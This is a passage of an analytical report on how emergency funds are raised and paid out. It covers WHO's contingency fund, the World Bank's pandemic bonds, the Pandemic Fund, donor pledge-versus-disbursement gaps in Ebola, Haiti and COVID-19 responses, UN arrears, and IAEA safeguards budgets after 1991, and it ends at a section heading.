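The EBRD had to keep asking donors for money long after the Chernobyl accident. Raising money this way in an epidemic lets the outbreak grow while governments decide whether to contribute. If cases double every three weeks, an outbreak is 16 times as large after 12 weeks. After Ebola killed more than 11,300 people in West Africa in 2014–2016, governments tried standing funds, which hold money before an emergency begins.

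A standing fund has to raise money between epidemics, when donors have less reason to think about them. It also needs a rule for releasing the money and a way to replenish it. WHO decides when to release money from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE), while the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) relied largely on a formula. The newer Pandemic Fund mainly helps countries prepare for outbreaks. A fund's fill rate is the money it receives divided by its target.

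### WHO's contingency fund

WHO created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE) in 2015 with a target of $100 million. All the money comes from voluntary contributions. Donors can't earmark them for particular activities, and any money an operation doesn't spend goes back to the fund, according to WHO's *Contributions*. WHO can release money within 24 hours of a request, to cover the period before other funding arrives.

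The dates in WHO's *Allocations* (2026) support the claim that WHO releases emergency funds quickly. WHO released $5 million for Myanmar on 29 March 2025, the day after a major earthquake. It released $300,000 for a Marburg virus outbreak in Ethiopia on 13 November 2025 and another $700,000 two weeks later. Ethiopia declared the outbreak over in January 2026. But the amounts are small. In 2025 WHO allocated $29.6 million to 24 emergencies, an average of about $1.2 million each.

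Refilling the fund has been harder. The table's figures for 2015–2025 come from WHO's list of contributors. The 2026 figure is the total in WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* (2026), and it includes one small pledge.

| Year | Received | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $14.3 million | 14% |
| 2016 | $18.3 million | 18% |
| 2017 | $12.8 million | 13% |
| 2018 | $37.3 million | 37% |
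| 2019 | $53.9 million | 54% |
| 2020 | $22.8 million | 23% |
| 2021 | $46.3 million | 46% |
| 2022 | $80.0 million | 80% |
| 2023 | $34.5 million | 35% |
| 2024 | $22.0 million | 22% |
| 2025 | $10.6 million | 11% |
| 2026, to 16 November | $19.5 million | 19% |

These rates are a strict test, because the $100 million is the amount the fund should hold, and a fund that spends $30 million a year needs only that much in contributions to stay level. Recently the CFE has not received even enough to replace what it spends. In 2024 and 2025, WHO released $81.1 million from the fund and received $32.6 million. Health Policy Watch's *Grim warning of dwindling funds for emergencies* reports that a WHO emergency director told member states the fund entered 2026 with just $19.5 million.

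Contributions to the standing fund rose in 2018 and 2019, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). They fell by more than half in 2020, the first year of COVID-19, probably because donors were paying for the COVID-19 response directly instead of through the fund. They rose again in 2021 and 2022.

The totals also depend heavily on two governments. The United States has given only once, in 2022, and without its $50 million the fill rate that year would have been 30%. Germany has provided 39% of all the money since 2015. Its contribution fell from $10.6 million in 2024 to $110,000 in 2025, which accounts for nearly all of that year's decline. It gave $2.3 million in 2026, but its draft budget for 2027 includes a 15.3% cut to the flexible health fund that covers voluntary contributions to WHO (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health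 Funding*).

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which the World Bank launched in 2016, could pay the world's poorest countries through two windows. The cash window held donor money that a steering body could spend at its discretion. The insurance window, which opened in July 2017, offered up to $425 million for severe outbreaks that crossed borders. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for three years of coverage, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

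Most of the cover came from catastrophe bonds. Investors paid $320 million for the bonds and received interest. If an outbreak met the agreed conditions, they would lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they would get it back after three years. The rest of the cover came from swaps, contracts in which insurers received a premium and promised to pay under the same conditions. The Bank divided the cover into two classes. The interest rates below come from GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* and are on top of Libor, then a standard benchmark rate.

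| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Interest on the bonds above Libor | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Share payable for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
| Most it could pay for a coronavirus | $45.84 million | $150 million |

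The most the insurance could pay for COVID-19 was therefore $195.84 million, or 46% of the headline figure. An outbreak of a coronavirus had to meet all of these conditions at once:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- It had caused at least 250 cases.
- It had killed at least 250 people in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- It had killed at least 20 people in each of two or more countries.
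- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, as judged by an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

Investors need a trigger like this because they won't risk money on someone's opinion of how serious an outbreak is. Each extra condition also makes a payout less likely, which lowers the premium. In *The future of pandemic financing*, Meenan suggests that cost probably played a part in the decision to include the growth condition. He argues that the condition made the trigger slow and hard to understand, and that slightly different case numbers could have prevented the COVID-19 payout.

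### No payout for Ebola in the DRC

The Ebola outbreak that began in the DRC in August 2018 killed more than 2,280 people in nearly two years. Class B covered Ebola but paid nothing, reportedly because the virus had not killed enough people in a second country. Artemis, a news service for the catastrophe bond market, defended this, arguing that the PEF was for pandemic threats and this was a single-country outbreak.

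That reading of the contract is accurate, but the contract was badly suited to the PEF's purpose. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* describes the aim as helping to prevent outbreaks from becoming pandemics. Responders in the DRC kept the virus from spreading widely in Rwanda and Uganda, partly by vaccinating patients' contacts. Their success made an insurance payout less likely, even though WHO received only $276 million of the $570 million it sought for the outbreak.

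The cash window of the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility gave $50 million in 2019 for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), but it was slow to start. The steering body approved up to $20 million on 19 February 2019, more than six months into the outbreak, and paid only half of it at first, according to the World Bank's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility approves up to US$ 20 million contribution* (2019). An earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC had received $11.4 million in 2018.

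### The COVID-19 payout

COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but the money took months to reach countries:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | WHO declares a global health emergency |
| 31 March | Case growth first satisfies the formula |
| 16 April | AIR Worldwide reports that the outbreak has met every condition |
| 24 April | Insurers pay $63.3 million |
| 27 April | The steering body divides the money among 64 countries |
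| 15 May | The bonds supply the other $132.5 million |
| 30 September | The Bank has transferred all the money |

Counted from the end of December 2019, when WHO learned of the outbreak, the 12-week rule alone prevented any payout before late March. AIR Worldwide then needed two weeks of data to confirm the growth. The average country received about $3.1 million. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group called the funding "small and not rapid" in *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*.

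The Bank defends the timing by saying that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the trigger was met. By that measure, the money came early in their epidemics. But poor countries were testing few people, and Meenan points out that the cases came from 59 countries, already a clear sign of a severe crisis. The Bank's argument also covers only the trigger date, and some of the money took another five months to arrive.

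Critics also objected to the investors' profits. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) reported that investors had received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February 2020, when the insurance had not yet paid out.

Investors' final returns depended on which bonds they held. Holders of the Class B bonds lost all $95 million of their capital, after earning roughly $30 million in interest above Libor. Holders of the Class A bonds lost $37.5 million but earned about $44 million, a small net gain. These estimates leave out the Libor part of the interest and the insurers' premiums, which is probably why they total less than the Bretton Woods Project's figure.

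The insurance benefited donors financially, paying out 1.8 times the $107.2 million they had put in. If they had put that money into the cash window instead, they would have had $88.6 million less to give, but they could have spent it on Ebola in 2018 or on COVID-19 in January 2020, when the aim was to provide money early. The return also depended on a pandemic occurring within the three years of cover.

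The cover expired on 15 July 2020 and the Bank did not renew it. After criticism of the delayed payout, a spokesperson said there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0", and the whole facility closed in April 2021. The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued for improving the PEF, since asking for money after a crisis has started also causes delays. A simpler trigger would have helped, but investors would probably have charged more for it. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms*, a chapter that includes a case study of the PEF, notes that there are no established standards for building triggers into epidemic financing.

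### The Pandemic Fund

Governments created the Pandemic Fund in 2022, at the request of the G20 group of large economies, to strengthen disease surveillance, laboratories and health workforces before an outbreak. The World Bank holds the money, a board awards grants to countries and regional bodies, and organizations such as WHO help carry out the projects.

Donors pledged $1.4 billion at the Pandemic Fund's launch, against an estimated need of $10.5 billion a year (Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*). In 2024 the fund sought at least $2 billion more. Pledges for that round reached $982 million, or 49% of the target, at an event in Brazil (Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*). By June 2026 total pledges since the launch had reached nearly $3 billion.

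Donors had paid the Pandemic Fund less than they pledged. By June 2025, it had received $1.73 billion, including $448 million in the previous 12 months, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025). Even if all $448 million was for the second fundraising round, it would cover only 22% of that round's target. The United States had not yet signed an agreement for $417 million of its pledge.

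The fill rates of all three funds fell after their best years. The table uses the $425 million of insurance as the target for the PEF and the $10.5 billion yearly need as the target for the Pandemic Fund. Nobody expected the Pandemic Fund to meet that need alone, so the change in its fill rate is more informative than the level.

| Fund | Earlier fill rate | Later fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| CFE | 80% in 2022 | 11% in 2025 |
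| PEF insurance | 100% from July 2017 to July 2020 | 0% afterwards |
| Pandemic Fund | About 7% a year to June 2024 | 4% in the year to June 2025 |

The Pandemic Fund was short of donations and also slow to spend the money it had. By June 2025 it had transferred only $225 million to projects and still held $1.6 billion, of which it had promised $640 million. It had earned $169 million in investment income on the unspent money. Some of this delay is normal because preparedness projects take years, but countries can't use the money to train laboratory staff until they receive it.

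In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund's board awarded another $499.6 million to 20 projects, bringing total grants to $1.4 billion for 67 projects covering 128 countries. The fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports that demand was more than six times the money available. It also puts the fund's "portfolio" at $11.5 billion, but grants make up only 12% of that. The rest is $6.1 billion from international partners and $4.0 billion from the countries' own budgets. The fund says its grants mobilized this money, but some of it would surely have gone to health systems anyway, and the total does not show how much.

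WHO is the largest recipient among the organizations carrying out the projects, with $397 million of the $826 million approved by June 2025. That is slightly more than the roughly $372 million the CFE has raised since 2015, but WHO must spend it on agreed projects and can't keep it in reserve for the next emergency.

### Ebola in 2026

The funds faced a much harder test in 2026. On 15 May, laboratories confirmed that the DRC had an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or treatment. By 2 December, the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

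WHO released $500,000 from the CFE on the day of the confirmation and another $3.4 million four days later. In June, WHO and the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, published a six-month response plan costing $518 million (WHO (2026)). At that rate, the CFE's $3.9 million would pay for less than a day and a half of the plan. The full $100 million the CFE is supposed to hold would last about five weeks, long enough for other money to start arriving.

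The Pandemic Fund could offer more because it had recently prepared for emergencies. During the 2024 mpox outbreak, it quickly sent $129 million to affected countries, but Devex's *The Pandemic Fund considers an emergency financing model* explains that the timing was lucky because the board was already considering applications from several of those countries, which could easily adapt them to mpox. The fund then adopted emergency procedures for outbreaks that start when the board isn't already considering applications.

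The board activated these procedures for Ebola two weeks after the confirmation and made up to $220.6 million available. Most of this was not extra money. The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) shows that $175.7 million, or 80%, would come from changing projects already under way in nine countries, and the rest from approving planned projects sooner. Changing existing projects let countries act faster, but they had to give up or postpone some of the preparation that the grants were for. The Independent Panel's *Emergency Financing for the Ebola Outbreak*, by a group of experts on pandemic preparedness, asked donors to state whether their Ebola money was new or reprogrammed.

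Governments also pledged large sums. *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026) counts roughly $1.9 billion in pledges within about six weeks of WHO declaring a global emergency on 17 May. That seems too high, because it includes $518 million that was still being raised for the response plan. Without that amount, the total would be about $1.4 billion, which is still more than 350 times what the CFE provided.

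### Panic and neglect

Health officials use the phrase "panic and neglect" to describe how governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. Aid from all major donors to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone doubled between 2013 and 2015, then dropped quickly once the Ebola epidemic there ended. The Pandemic Fund's stated purpose is to break this cycle.

The cuts before the 2026 outbreak were much larger than the standing funds could replace. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues report that USAID funding for the DRC fell from $1.2 billion to $715 million in the 2025 fiscal year. That funding covered many kinds of aid besides health, but the $485 million drop was more than twice what the Pandemic Fund had transferred to projects in all countries by June 2025. WHO's emergency programme had a $553 million funding gap over 2024 and 2025, and WHO cut its emergency appeal for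 2026 by a third to $1 billion (L'Orient Today's *WHO cuts appeal for health emergencies by a third to $1 billion* (2026)).

del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues argue that the aid cuts help explain the scale of the 2026 outbreak. They contrast it with an outbreak of the same virus in the DRC in 2012. Experts from the United States, Canada and Uganda were already working in the region or could get there within days, and the outbreak ended after 59 cases without an emergency appeal. In 2026 the virus may have been spreading since February, about three months before anyone alerted WHO. A fund that pays within 24 hours can't help with an outbreak that nobody has noticed.

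The comparison is suggestive, but the effect of the cuts is hard to separate from other causes. The 2026 outbreak is in a war zone where many people distrust health workers. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* that an attack on one town in November killed 66 people and burned down three health facilities. The DRC also had an active Pandemic Fund project when the outbreak began, so it had some preparedness money.

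The emergency has done little to refill the CFE. In mid-July WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) called the balance "critically low" and reported that donors had given or pledged more than $17 million so far that year. By 16 November the total had risen to $19.5 million, while confirmed Ebola cases in the DRC had risen from 1,333 at the end of June to more than 11,000.

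## From pledge to payment

Governments pledged well over $1 billion within about six weeks of the 2026 Ebola emergency, but a pledge is a nonbinding public promise, and an organization can't use it to pay nurses. The pledge becomes a commitment when the donor signs an agreement to pay, and a disbursement when the donor transfers the money. The organization then has to spend it, often by passing it to a charity or government that does the work.

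### How a $10 million pledge shrinks

Suppose a minister promises $10 million during an epidemic. If the ministry had already budgeted $3 million of this for the same country and relabelled it, only $7 million is new. Another $2 million might be protective suits, valued at the donor's own prices. If the organization could have bought them for $1 million, the pledge is worth $1 million less to it than the announced amount. Double counting can also inflate the total for all donors, for example when a government gives through the World Bank and both announce the same money.

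Before signing an agreement, a donor government may need its legislature to approve the money. It may also set conditions, such as an audit or an election in the recipient country. The agreement may spread the payments over several years. If the donor promised euros and the euro falls by 10% against the dollar, an organization with costs in dollars loses a tenth of the money's value even when the donor pays in full.

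After the donor pays, the money can be hard to follow. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, runs a public database of emergency aid that traces each payment only to its first recipient. The database can therefore show money as paid while it is still in a UN agency's account.

### Ebola in West Africa

WHO learned of the West African Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014. Grépin (2015), in *International donations to the Ebola virus outbreak*, used OCHA's database to compare what donors promised and paid with what international agencies asked for. The requests grew more than 300-fold in eight months:

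| Date in 2014 | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Early April | $4.8 million |
| 1 August | $71 million |
| Late August | $490 million |
| About a week later | $600 million |
| 16 September | Nearly $1 billion |
| Mid-November | $1.5 billion |

By 31 December donors had pledged $2.89 billion and paid $1.09 billion, or 38% of the pledges and 73% of the latest request. The United States had paid or signed agreements for 95% of its pledges, while the World Bank had done so for only about half.

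Grépin estimates that the affected countries did not receive $500 million until at least mid-October, or $1 billion until at least December. These dates may be too early, because the database has limited information on when donors paid. Grépin concludes that donors were generous enough but the money moved too slowly.

Late requests also delayed the money. Donors pledged $7 million in response to the April appeal, more than WHO had asked for. The request for $490 million came five months after the first alert, and $500 million could have arrived about seven weeks after that at the earliest. Nobody made a much larger request in the spring, though donors might have refused one.

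### Haiti after the earthquake

After an earthquake devastated Haiti in January 2010, 55 governments and multilateral institutions pledged money for recovery at a conference in New York on 31 March. The UN Office of the Special Envoy for Haiti, led by Bill Clinton, then tracked whether they paid. The office's counts below come from its *Analysis shows 52.9 percent disbursement rate for Haiti recovery* (2012), the US health policy organization KFF, the Washington think tank CEPR and HaitiLibre's *53.2% of the promises kept, by the international community* (2012). All the counts exclude about $1 billion in debt relief.

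| Date of count | Years covered by the pledges | Pledged | Disbursed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 2010 | $2.01 billion | $1.28 billion | 63.6% |
| June 2011 | 2010–2011 | $4.6 billion | $1.74 billion | 37.8% |
| December 2011 | 2010–2011 | $4.50 billion | $2.38 billion | 52.9% |
| April 2012 | 2010–2012 | $5.48 billion | $2.48 billion | 45.3% |
| November 2012 | 2010–2012 | $5.33 billion | $2.84 billion | 53.2% |

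The amount disbursed rose every time, but the percentage fell twice because the office had added another year of pledges to the total. By April 2012, donors had paid $96 million more than by the previous December, according to CEPR (2012), but the percentage had dropped by more than seven points.

In early 2011 many donors said they were waiting for Haiti's new government to take power. CEPR was sceptical, because disbursements had risen by only about $30 million between March and June. But donors paid roughly $640 million in the second half of the year, so the explanation may have been partly true. The United States government had disbursed $120 million by June 2011 of the more than $900 million that Congress had appropriated, so legislative approval was not its main obstacle.

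Some of the money donors had paid was also slow to arrive. Donors put $105.8 million into the Haiti Reconstruction Fund to support the government's budget, but only $25 million of it had reached the government, according to Caribbean Journal's *UN: Public Sector Donors in Haiti Have Disbursed $2.79 Billion Since 2010*.

### Tests, treatments and vaccines for COVID-19

The ACT-Accelerator was a partnership of WHO and other health organizations that developed COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines and supplied them to poorer countries. It had secured commitments of $18.9 billion by 29 October 2021, according to WHO's *Access to COVID-19 tools funding commitment tracker* (2022).

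The partnership then asked for much more, budgeting $23.4 billion for October 2021 to September 2022, including $16.8 billion in grants from governments and other donors. By February 2022, donors had pledged $814 million of the grants, or 5%, according to WHO. In October 2022, after the budget period had ended, the advocacy group Focus 2030 reported that $10.9 billion was still missing. The partnership had therefore secured about $5.9 billion, or 35% of the grants it wanted.

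Donors may have paid less than this, because WHO's tracker recorded commitments. Officials did not always distinguish commitments from payments. Devex's *ACT-A asks 55 countries for $16B amid significant underfunding* reports that WHO's Bruce Aylward said the partnership "received" nearly $19 billion in 2021. That is almost exactly WHO's total for commitments, so a large part of the money may not yet have arrived.

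According to WHO's *ACT-Accelerator funding tracker*, WHO also reduced the published funding gap when a group of organizations bought tests and sent them directly to countries. This was reasonable because the countries got the tests, but the partnership's own agencies received no cash from these purchases.

### Why published gaps differ

Estimates of the funding gap for the same crisis on the same day can differ widely, because one may compare payments with pledges and another with the amount requested, as in the Ebola figures for December 2014. They may also differ in whether they include loans, debt relief and donated goods. If the Haiti count of November 2012 had included the debt relief, and creditors had delivered all of it, the payment rate would have been about 61% instead of 53%.

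These choices can change the totals greatly. *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika* found that total disbursements for Ebola from 2014 to 2019 ranged from $2.5 billion to $13.1 billion, depending on the source. For the West African outbreak alone, a UN report gave a disbursement total almost six times Grépin's. It put pledges at more than $9 billion, which implies that donors had paid about two-thirds of what they pledged, compared with 38% in Grépin's data.

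The payment schedule matters too. Suppose donors pledge $160 million to a four-year programme, in eight half-yearly instalments of $20 million. After two and a half years, five instalments, totalling $100 million, are due and the donors have paid $80 million.

| Compared with | Amount | Paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pledge | $160 million | $80 million | 50% |
| Instalments due so far | $100 million | $80 million | 20% |

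Only $20 million is late, so the 20% gap is the fair measure of whether the donors have kept their promise. It is a poor guide to whether the programme has enough money. If the work needed $120 million by this point, the programme is a third short, partly because the payments were scheduled too late.

The Haiti figures show the same effect. At the end of 2010, donors were 36% short of what they had promised for that year and 72% short of the roughly $4.5 billion they had promised for 2010 and 2011 together.

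A count taken on a single date can also miss aid that arrives later. *Did aid to the Ebola crisis divert aid* shows that the United Kingdom gave Sierra Leone $478 million for Ebola from 2010 to 2019, including $189 million in 2014. A count at the end of 2014 would have included only 40% of the total.

### Unpaid dues and the UN's cash crisis

Dues involve no pledge, because members owe their shares once they have approved the budget. But members can still pay late or not at all. They owed the UN's regular budget $859 million at the end of 2023, a record at the time, and about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025.

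The United States owes most of this debt. On 30 September 2025 members owed $1.87 billion, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025). The United States owed $1.5 billion of it, China $192 million and Russia $72 million. A year later the total had fallen to $1.46 billion, as The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reported. The United States owed $1.31 billion, plus $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

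China pays late. In July 2026 it still owed about $430 million for the year, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). By the end of September, all members other than the United States together owed only about $150 million, so China must have paid most of its bill.

The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) describes several causes of the US debt to the UN. Since the 1980s the United States has paid some dues up to a year late. Congress has also capped the US share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, below the 26.15% the UN charges, and it bars payments for some activities. In July 2025 Congress took back money it had already approved, including $201.8 million from the account that pays dues and $361.2 million from the one for peacekeeping.

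Late dues force the UN to spend less than its members have approved. In 2024 it borrowed from its reserves to pay September's salaries, then drew further on those reserves in October and November. In 2025 it aimed to hold back about $600 million, or 16% of the regular budget, partly by restricting hiring. A 5% rise in dues after a crisis would have made little difference, because the UN was holding back three times as much. Guterres also asked peacekeeping missions to cut their spending by 15% and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel.

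By July 2026 the UN expected its regular budget to run out of cash at the end of August. Its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, planned to stop other payments so that the annual meeting of world leaders could go ahead in September. The United States then paid $725 million that month. Before the transfer, the UN finance expert Ronny Patz warned in *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* (The Jerusalem Post) that the UN might struggle to pay salaries in the last two or three months of the year without the money.

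### What gets governments to pay

A deadline is more likely to work if there is a penalty for missing it. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two years' dues. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 unless it paid more than the $725 million. This threat may have encouraged the payment, but Washington gave no reason for paying, and the money also arrived around the time of President Trump's expected speech to the Assembly. The rule is weak because a country can owe almost two years' dues without losing its vote. Ordinary due dates are even less effective, since 57 members still owed money for the regular budget nine months into 2025.

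Publishing who has paid makes it easier to put pressure on donors. CEPR credited the Special Envoy's office with helping to hold Haiti's donors to account. By September 2012, 22 of the 55 donors had paid everything they promised for 2010 and 2011, according to HaitiLibre's *International disbursement, promises kept to 52.3%*. Nobody knows how many would have paid without the tracking. The ACT-Accelerator's results were discouraging, even though WHO updated its tracker every two weeks and the partnership calculated a "fair share" for each wealthier country. In 2020–2021 only six countries met or exceeded theirs, while Devex reports that twenty gave nothing. The partnership added a 20% buffer to its next calculation because it expected some countries not to pay.

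There is a good argument for multi-year agreements but little direct evidence. A signed agreement gives an organization a firmer basis for planning than a pledge announced at a conference, and it saves the donor from having to decide again each year. The Haiti pledges covered several years and still weren't paid in full, but they were pledges rather than binding agreements. A better test would compare similar donors with and without signed agreements, and none of these three crises allows that comparison. Even a binding agreement depends on the legislature continuing to provide the money, and in 2025 the US Congress took back funds for dues that the country was already legally obliged to pay.

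## IAEA safeguards spending after the 1991 discoveries in Iraq

The IAEA's members took twelve years to agree to a lasting rise in dues for safeguards. In 1991, after the Gulf War, governments learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its civilian facilities. Over the next six years, members gave the inspectors much wider powers, but they kept the regular budget under its old ceiling until 2003. In the meantime, the agency relied on voluntary contributions, mostly from the United States.

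### New powers for inspectors

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras, so they have a good chance of noticing if some goes missing. Iraq had hidden its weapons work from the agency, and inspectors could not discover that work by checking the declared material.

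A State Department official told GAO that governments had been reluctant to accept more intrusive inspections before 1991. The discovery overcame much of that reluctance:

| Date | Step | Time since the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1993 | Board reaffirms the agency's right to inspect undeclared locations | 1 to 2 years |
| 1995 | Board approves new measures under existing agreements | 4 years |
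| May 1997 | Board approves the Model Additional Protocol | 6 years |
| July 2003 | Board agrees to a larger regular budget | 12 years |
| January 2004 | Members owe the first of the higher dues | More than 12 years |

The 1995 measures and the Model Additional Protocol came out of Programme 93+2, a study that the IAEA began in 1993 and meant to finish in two years. The 1995 measures were the reforms that needed no new legal authority, and the Protocol covered the rest. Under the 1995 measures, inspectors could take samples of dust, soil and water at places they already visited, to look for traces of secret enrichment or reprocessing, the two ways of making bomb material. They could also make more unannounced visits and use equipment that sends data to headquarters.

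The Model Additional Protocol goes further. Each country that signs its own agreement based on this template must report on its nuclear research, its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and every building on its nuclear sites. It must also let inspectors visit undeclared or suspect places at short notice.

Each country had to accept a protocol based on the template before inspectors gained these rights there. By March 1998, only seven countries without nuclear weapons had signed one. In 2005, GAO found that 120 of the NPT's 189 members, including the United States, had not brought one into force. The new powers therefore came slowly, as the budget increase did, although some were in use years before the regular budget rose.

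In May 1997, the same month the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, the IAEA warned its members that it lacked the resources to keep up with its growing workload. Six months later, the US ambassador in Vienna told GAO that getting many countries to ratify the protocol early mattered more than having a plan for implementing the new safeguards system.

### Who paid for the extra work

GAO's figures for the safeguards budget start in 1989, before the Gulf War. They are in millions of US dollars and are not adjusted for inflation.

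| Year | Regular budget | Extrabudgetary funds | US share of extrabudgetary funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 52.7 | 3.8 | 55% |
| 1990 | 54.2 | 5.6 | 58% |
| 1991 | 57.1 | 4.3 | 60% |
| 1992 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 74% |
| 1993 | 64.9 | 8.9 | 69% |
| 1994 | 68.1 | 6.8 | 67% |
| 1995 | 72.2 | 14.0 | 84% |
| 1996 | 74.7 | 8.5 | 57% |
| 1997 | 78.3 | 19.5 | 87% |

From 1991 to 1997, the IAEA's regular safeguards budget rose by 37%, while extrabudgetary funds grew to four and a half times their earlier level. The United States supplied about 95% of the extrabudgetary increase. In constant 1997 dollars, the regular budget grew by $11.6 million and extrabudgetary funds by $14.8 million, so more than half of the real growth came from voluntary contributions.

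But 1997 was an unusually good year for donations, and the agency did not spend them all at once. Its extrabudgetary spending on safeguards that year was just under $11 million. GAO's average annual growth rates for 1989–1997, after inflation, show how much this matters:

| | Budget | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 2.28% | 2.68% |
| Extrabudgetary | 15.31% | 10.20% |
| Total | 3.72% | 3.38% |

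The main text of GAO's report compares a budget figure, 2.28%, with a spending figure, 10.20%. Comparing two budget figures or two spending figures is fairer, and on either measure voluntary contributions grew several times faster than dues.

The United States paid for things the regular budget could not cover. Its 1997 contribution included $7.2 million for equipment and $7.1 million for a support programme that lent the agency experts and tested new cameras. The table excludes another $16.5 million that US agencies gave in kind, mostly as laboratory work and staff time. The agency needed the equipment because it had 300 to 400 obsolete surveillance systems to replace over five years, and it blamed camera failures for most of its missed inspection targets.

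Safeguards costs also rose because the IAEA had more nuclear material to inspect. The amount under safeguards grew by 80% between 1989 and 1996, partly because Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and former Soviet states had accepted inspections. Inspectors became more efficient, and the real cost of safeguarding enough material for one bomb fell by 28%, from $1,359 to $978. But the agency would probably have needed more money even if Iraq had hidden nothing.

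### The promise of cost neutrality

Members had accepted the new system on the understanding that it would be "cost neutral". The IAEA meant that once the system was fully in place, safeguards would cost about the same each year as before, adjusted for inflation. It did not mean that it would recover the start-up costs.

In May 1996 the Director General estimated that the new measures would cost $34 million over six years, starting in 1997. That is about $5.7 million a year, or 7% of the regular safeguards budget for 1997. To pay for this, the agency planned to cut interim inspections at nuclear power reactors by two-thirds from 1999, and it expected to be cost-neutral by 2002.

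The reasoning behind the cut was sound. A country can't make a bomb from the plutonium in used reactor fuel without a reprocessing plant to extract it. If inspectors are confident that the country has no secret plant, they can check its reactors less often.

That confidence was hard to get. An IAEA official told GAO that a clean sample shows only that inspectors found no evidence. Canada wanted the agency to start planning for fewer inspections, but US officials thought it unwise to drop proven checks before the new ones had been shown to work, and GAO agreed with them. This was sensible security policy, but it meant running the old and new systems side by side for years, and the US government's own zero-growth policy left no room for that in the regular budget.

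Remote monitoring was likely to save only a modest amount. The agency thought it could save $2.3 million a year in inspections by installing remote equipment at 79 facilities. The equipment would cost $6.25 million to install and almost $1 million a year to run, so it would take nearly five years to pay for itself if it didn't break down. The agency would also need people to analyse the data. Inspectors' salaries made up 58% of direct inspection costs in 1996, and an agency director doubted that making fewer trips would let it employ many fewer inspectors.

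By 2005 the savings had not appeared. GAO found several reasons:

- Headquarters needed more staff to study data from remote equipment and public sources.
- Each day of the new short-notice visits took four days of preparation and analysis, compared with two for a routine inspection.
- Buying and maintaining the equipment could cost more than the agency saved on travel.
- The first countries to move to the new system had small nuclear programmes, so there were few inspections to cut.

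The IAEA still expected larger savings once Canada, Germany and Japan switched to the new system. That was plausible, but the potential savings were limited because inspection days accounted for only about 30% of the safeguards budget in 2003. Cutting two-thirds of all inspections, not just those at reactors, would have saved no more than 20% of that budget. The agency also lacked reliable estimates of what its other safeguards work cost, which made it hard to prove either that the new system saved money or that it needed more.

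### The price of consent

Another obstacle to any increase for safeguards was an informal rule that the IAEA should balance them against technical cooperation. In 1997 it spent $93.2 million on safeguards and $90.2 million on technical cooperation. Most developing countries had joined the agency for the equipment, training and expert advice that technical cooperation provides, and they considered it just as important as inspections. The United States received none of this help but was the programme's largest donor, mainly because it wanted the recipients to support safeguards and the NPT.

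The State Department warned that, because of this balance, any increase for safeguards would cost twice as much. The agency's Director General had said in November 1997 that the balance need not be dollar for dollar, and some large donors wanted to end it. It survived because the countries that benefited from it had enough votes to keep it.

Even if every increase for safeguards had to be matched by an equal increase for other programmes, the United States would have paid less through dues than through voluntary contributions. Its 1997 dues rates were about 28% for safeguards and 25% for everything else, so raising both budgets by $10 million would have cost it about $5.3 million a year. It paid 87% of voluntary contributions that year, so giving safeguards $10 million that way cost it $8.7 million. The matching increase therefore can't have been Washington's main reason for preferring to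 give voluntarily. Its worries about setting a precedent in other organizations and about Congress capping dues are better explanations.

### The 2003 package

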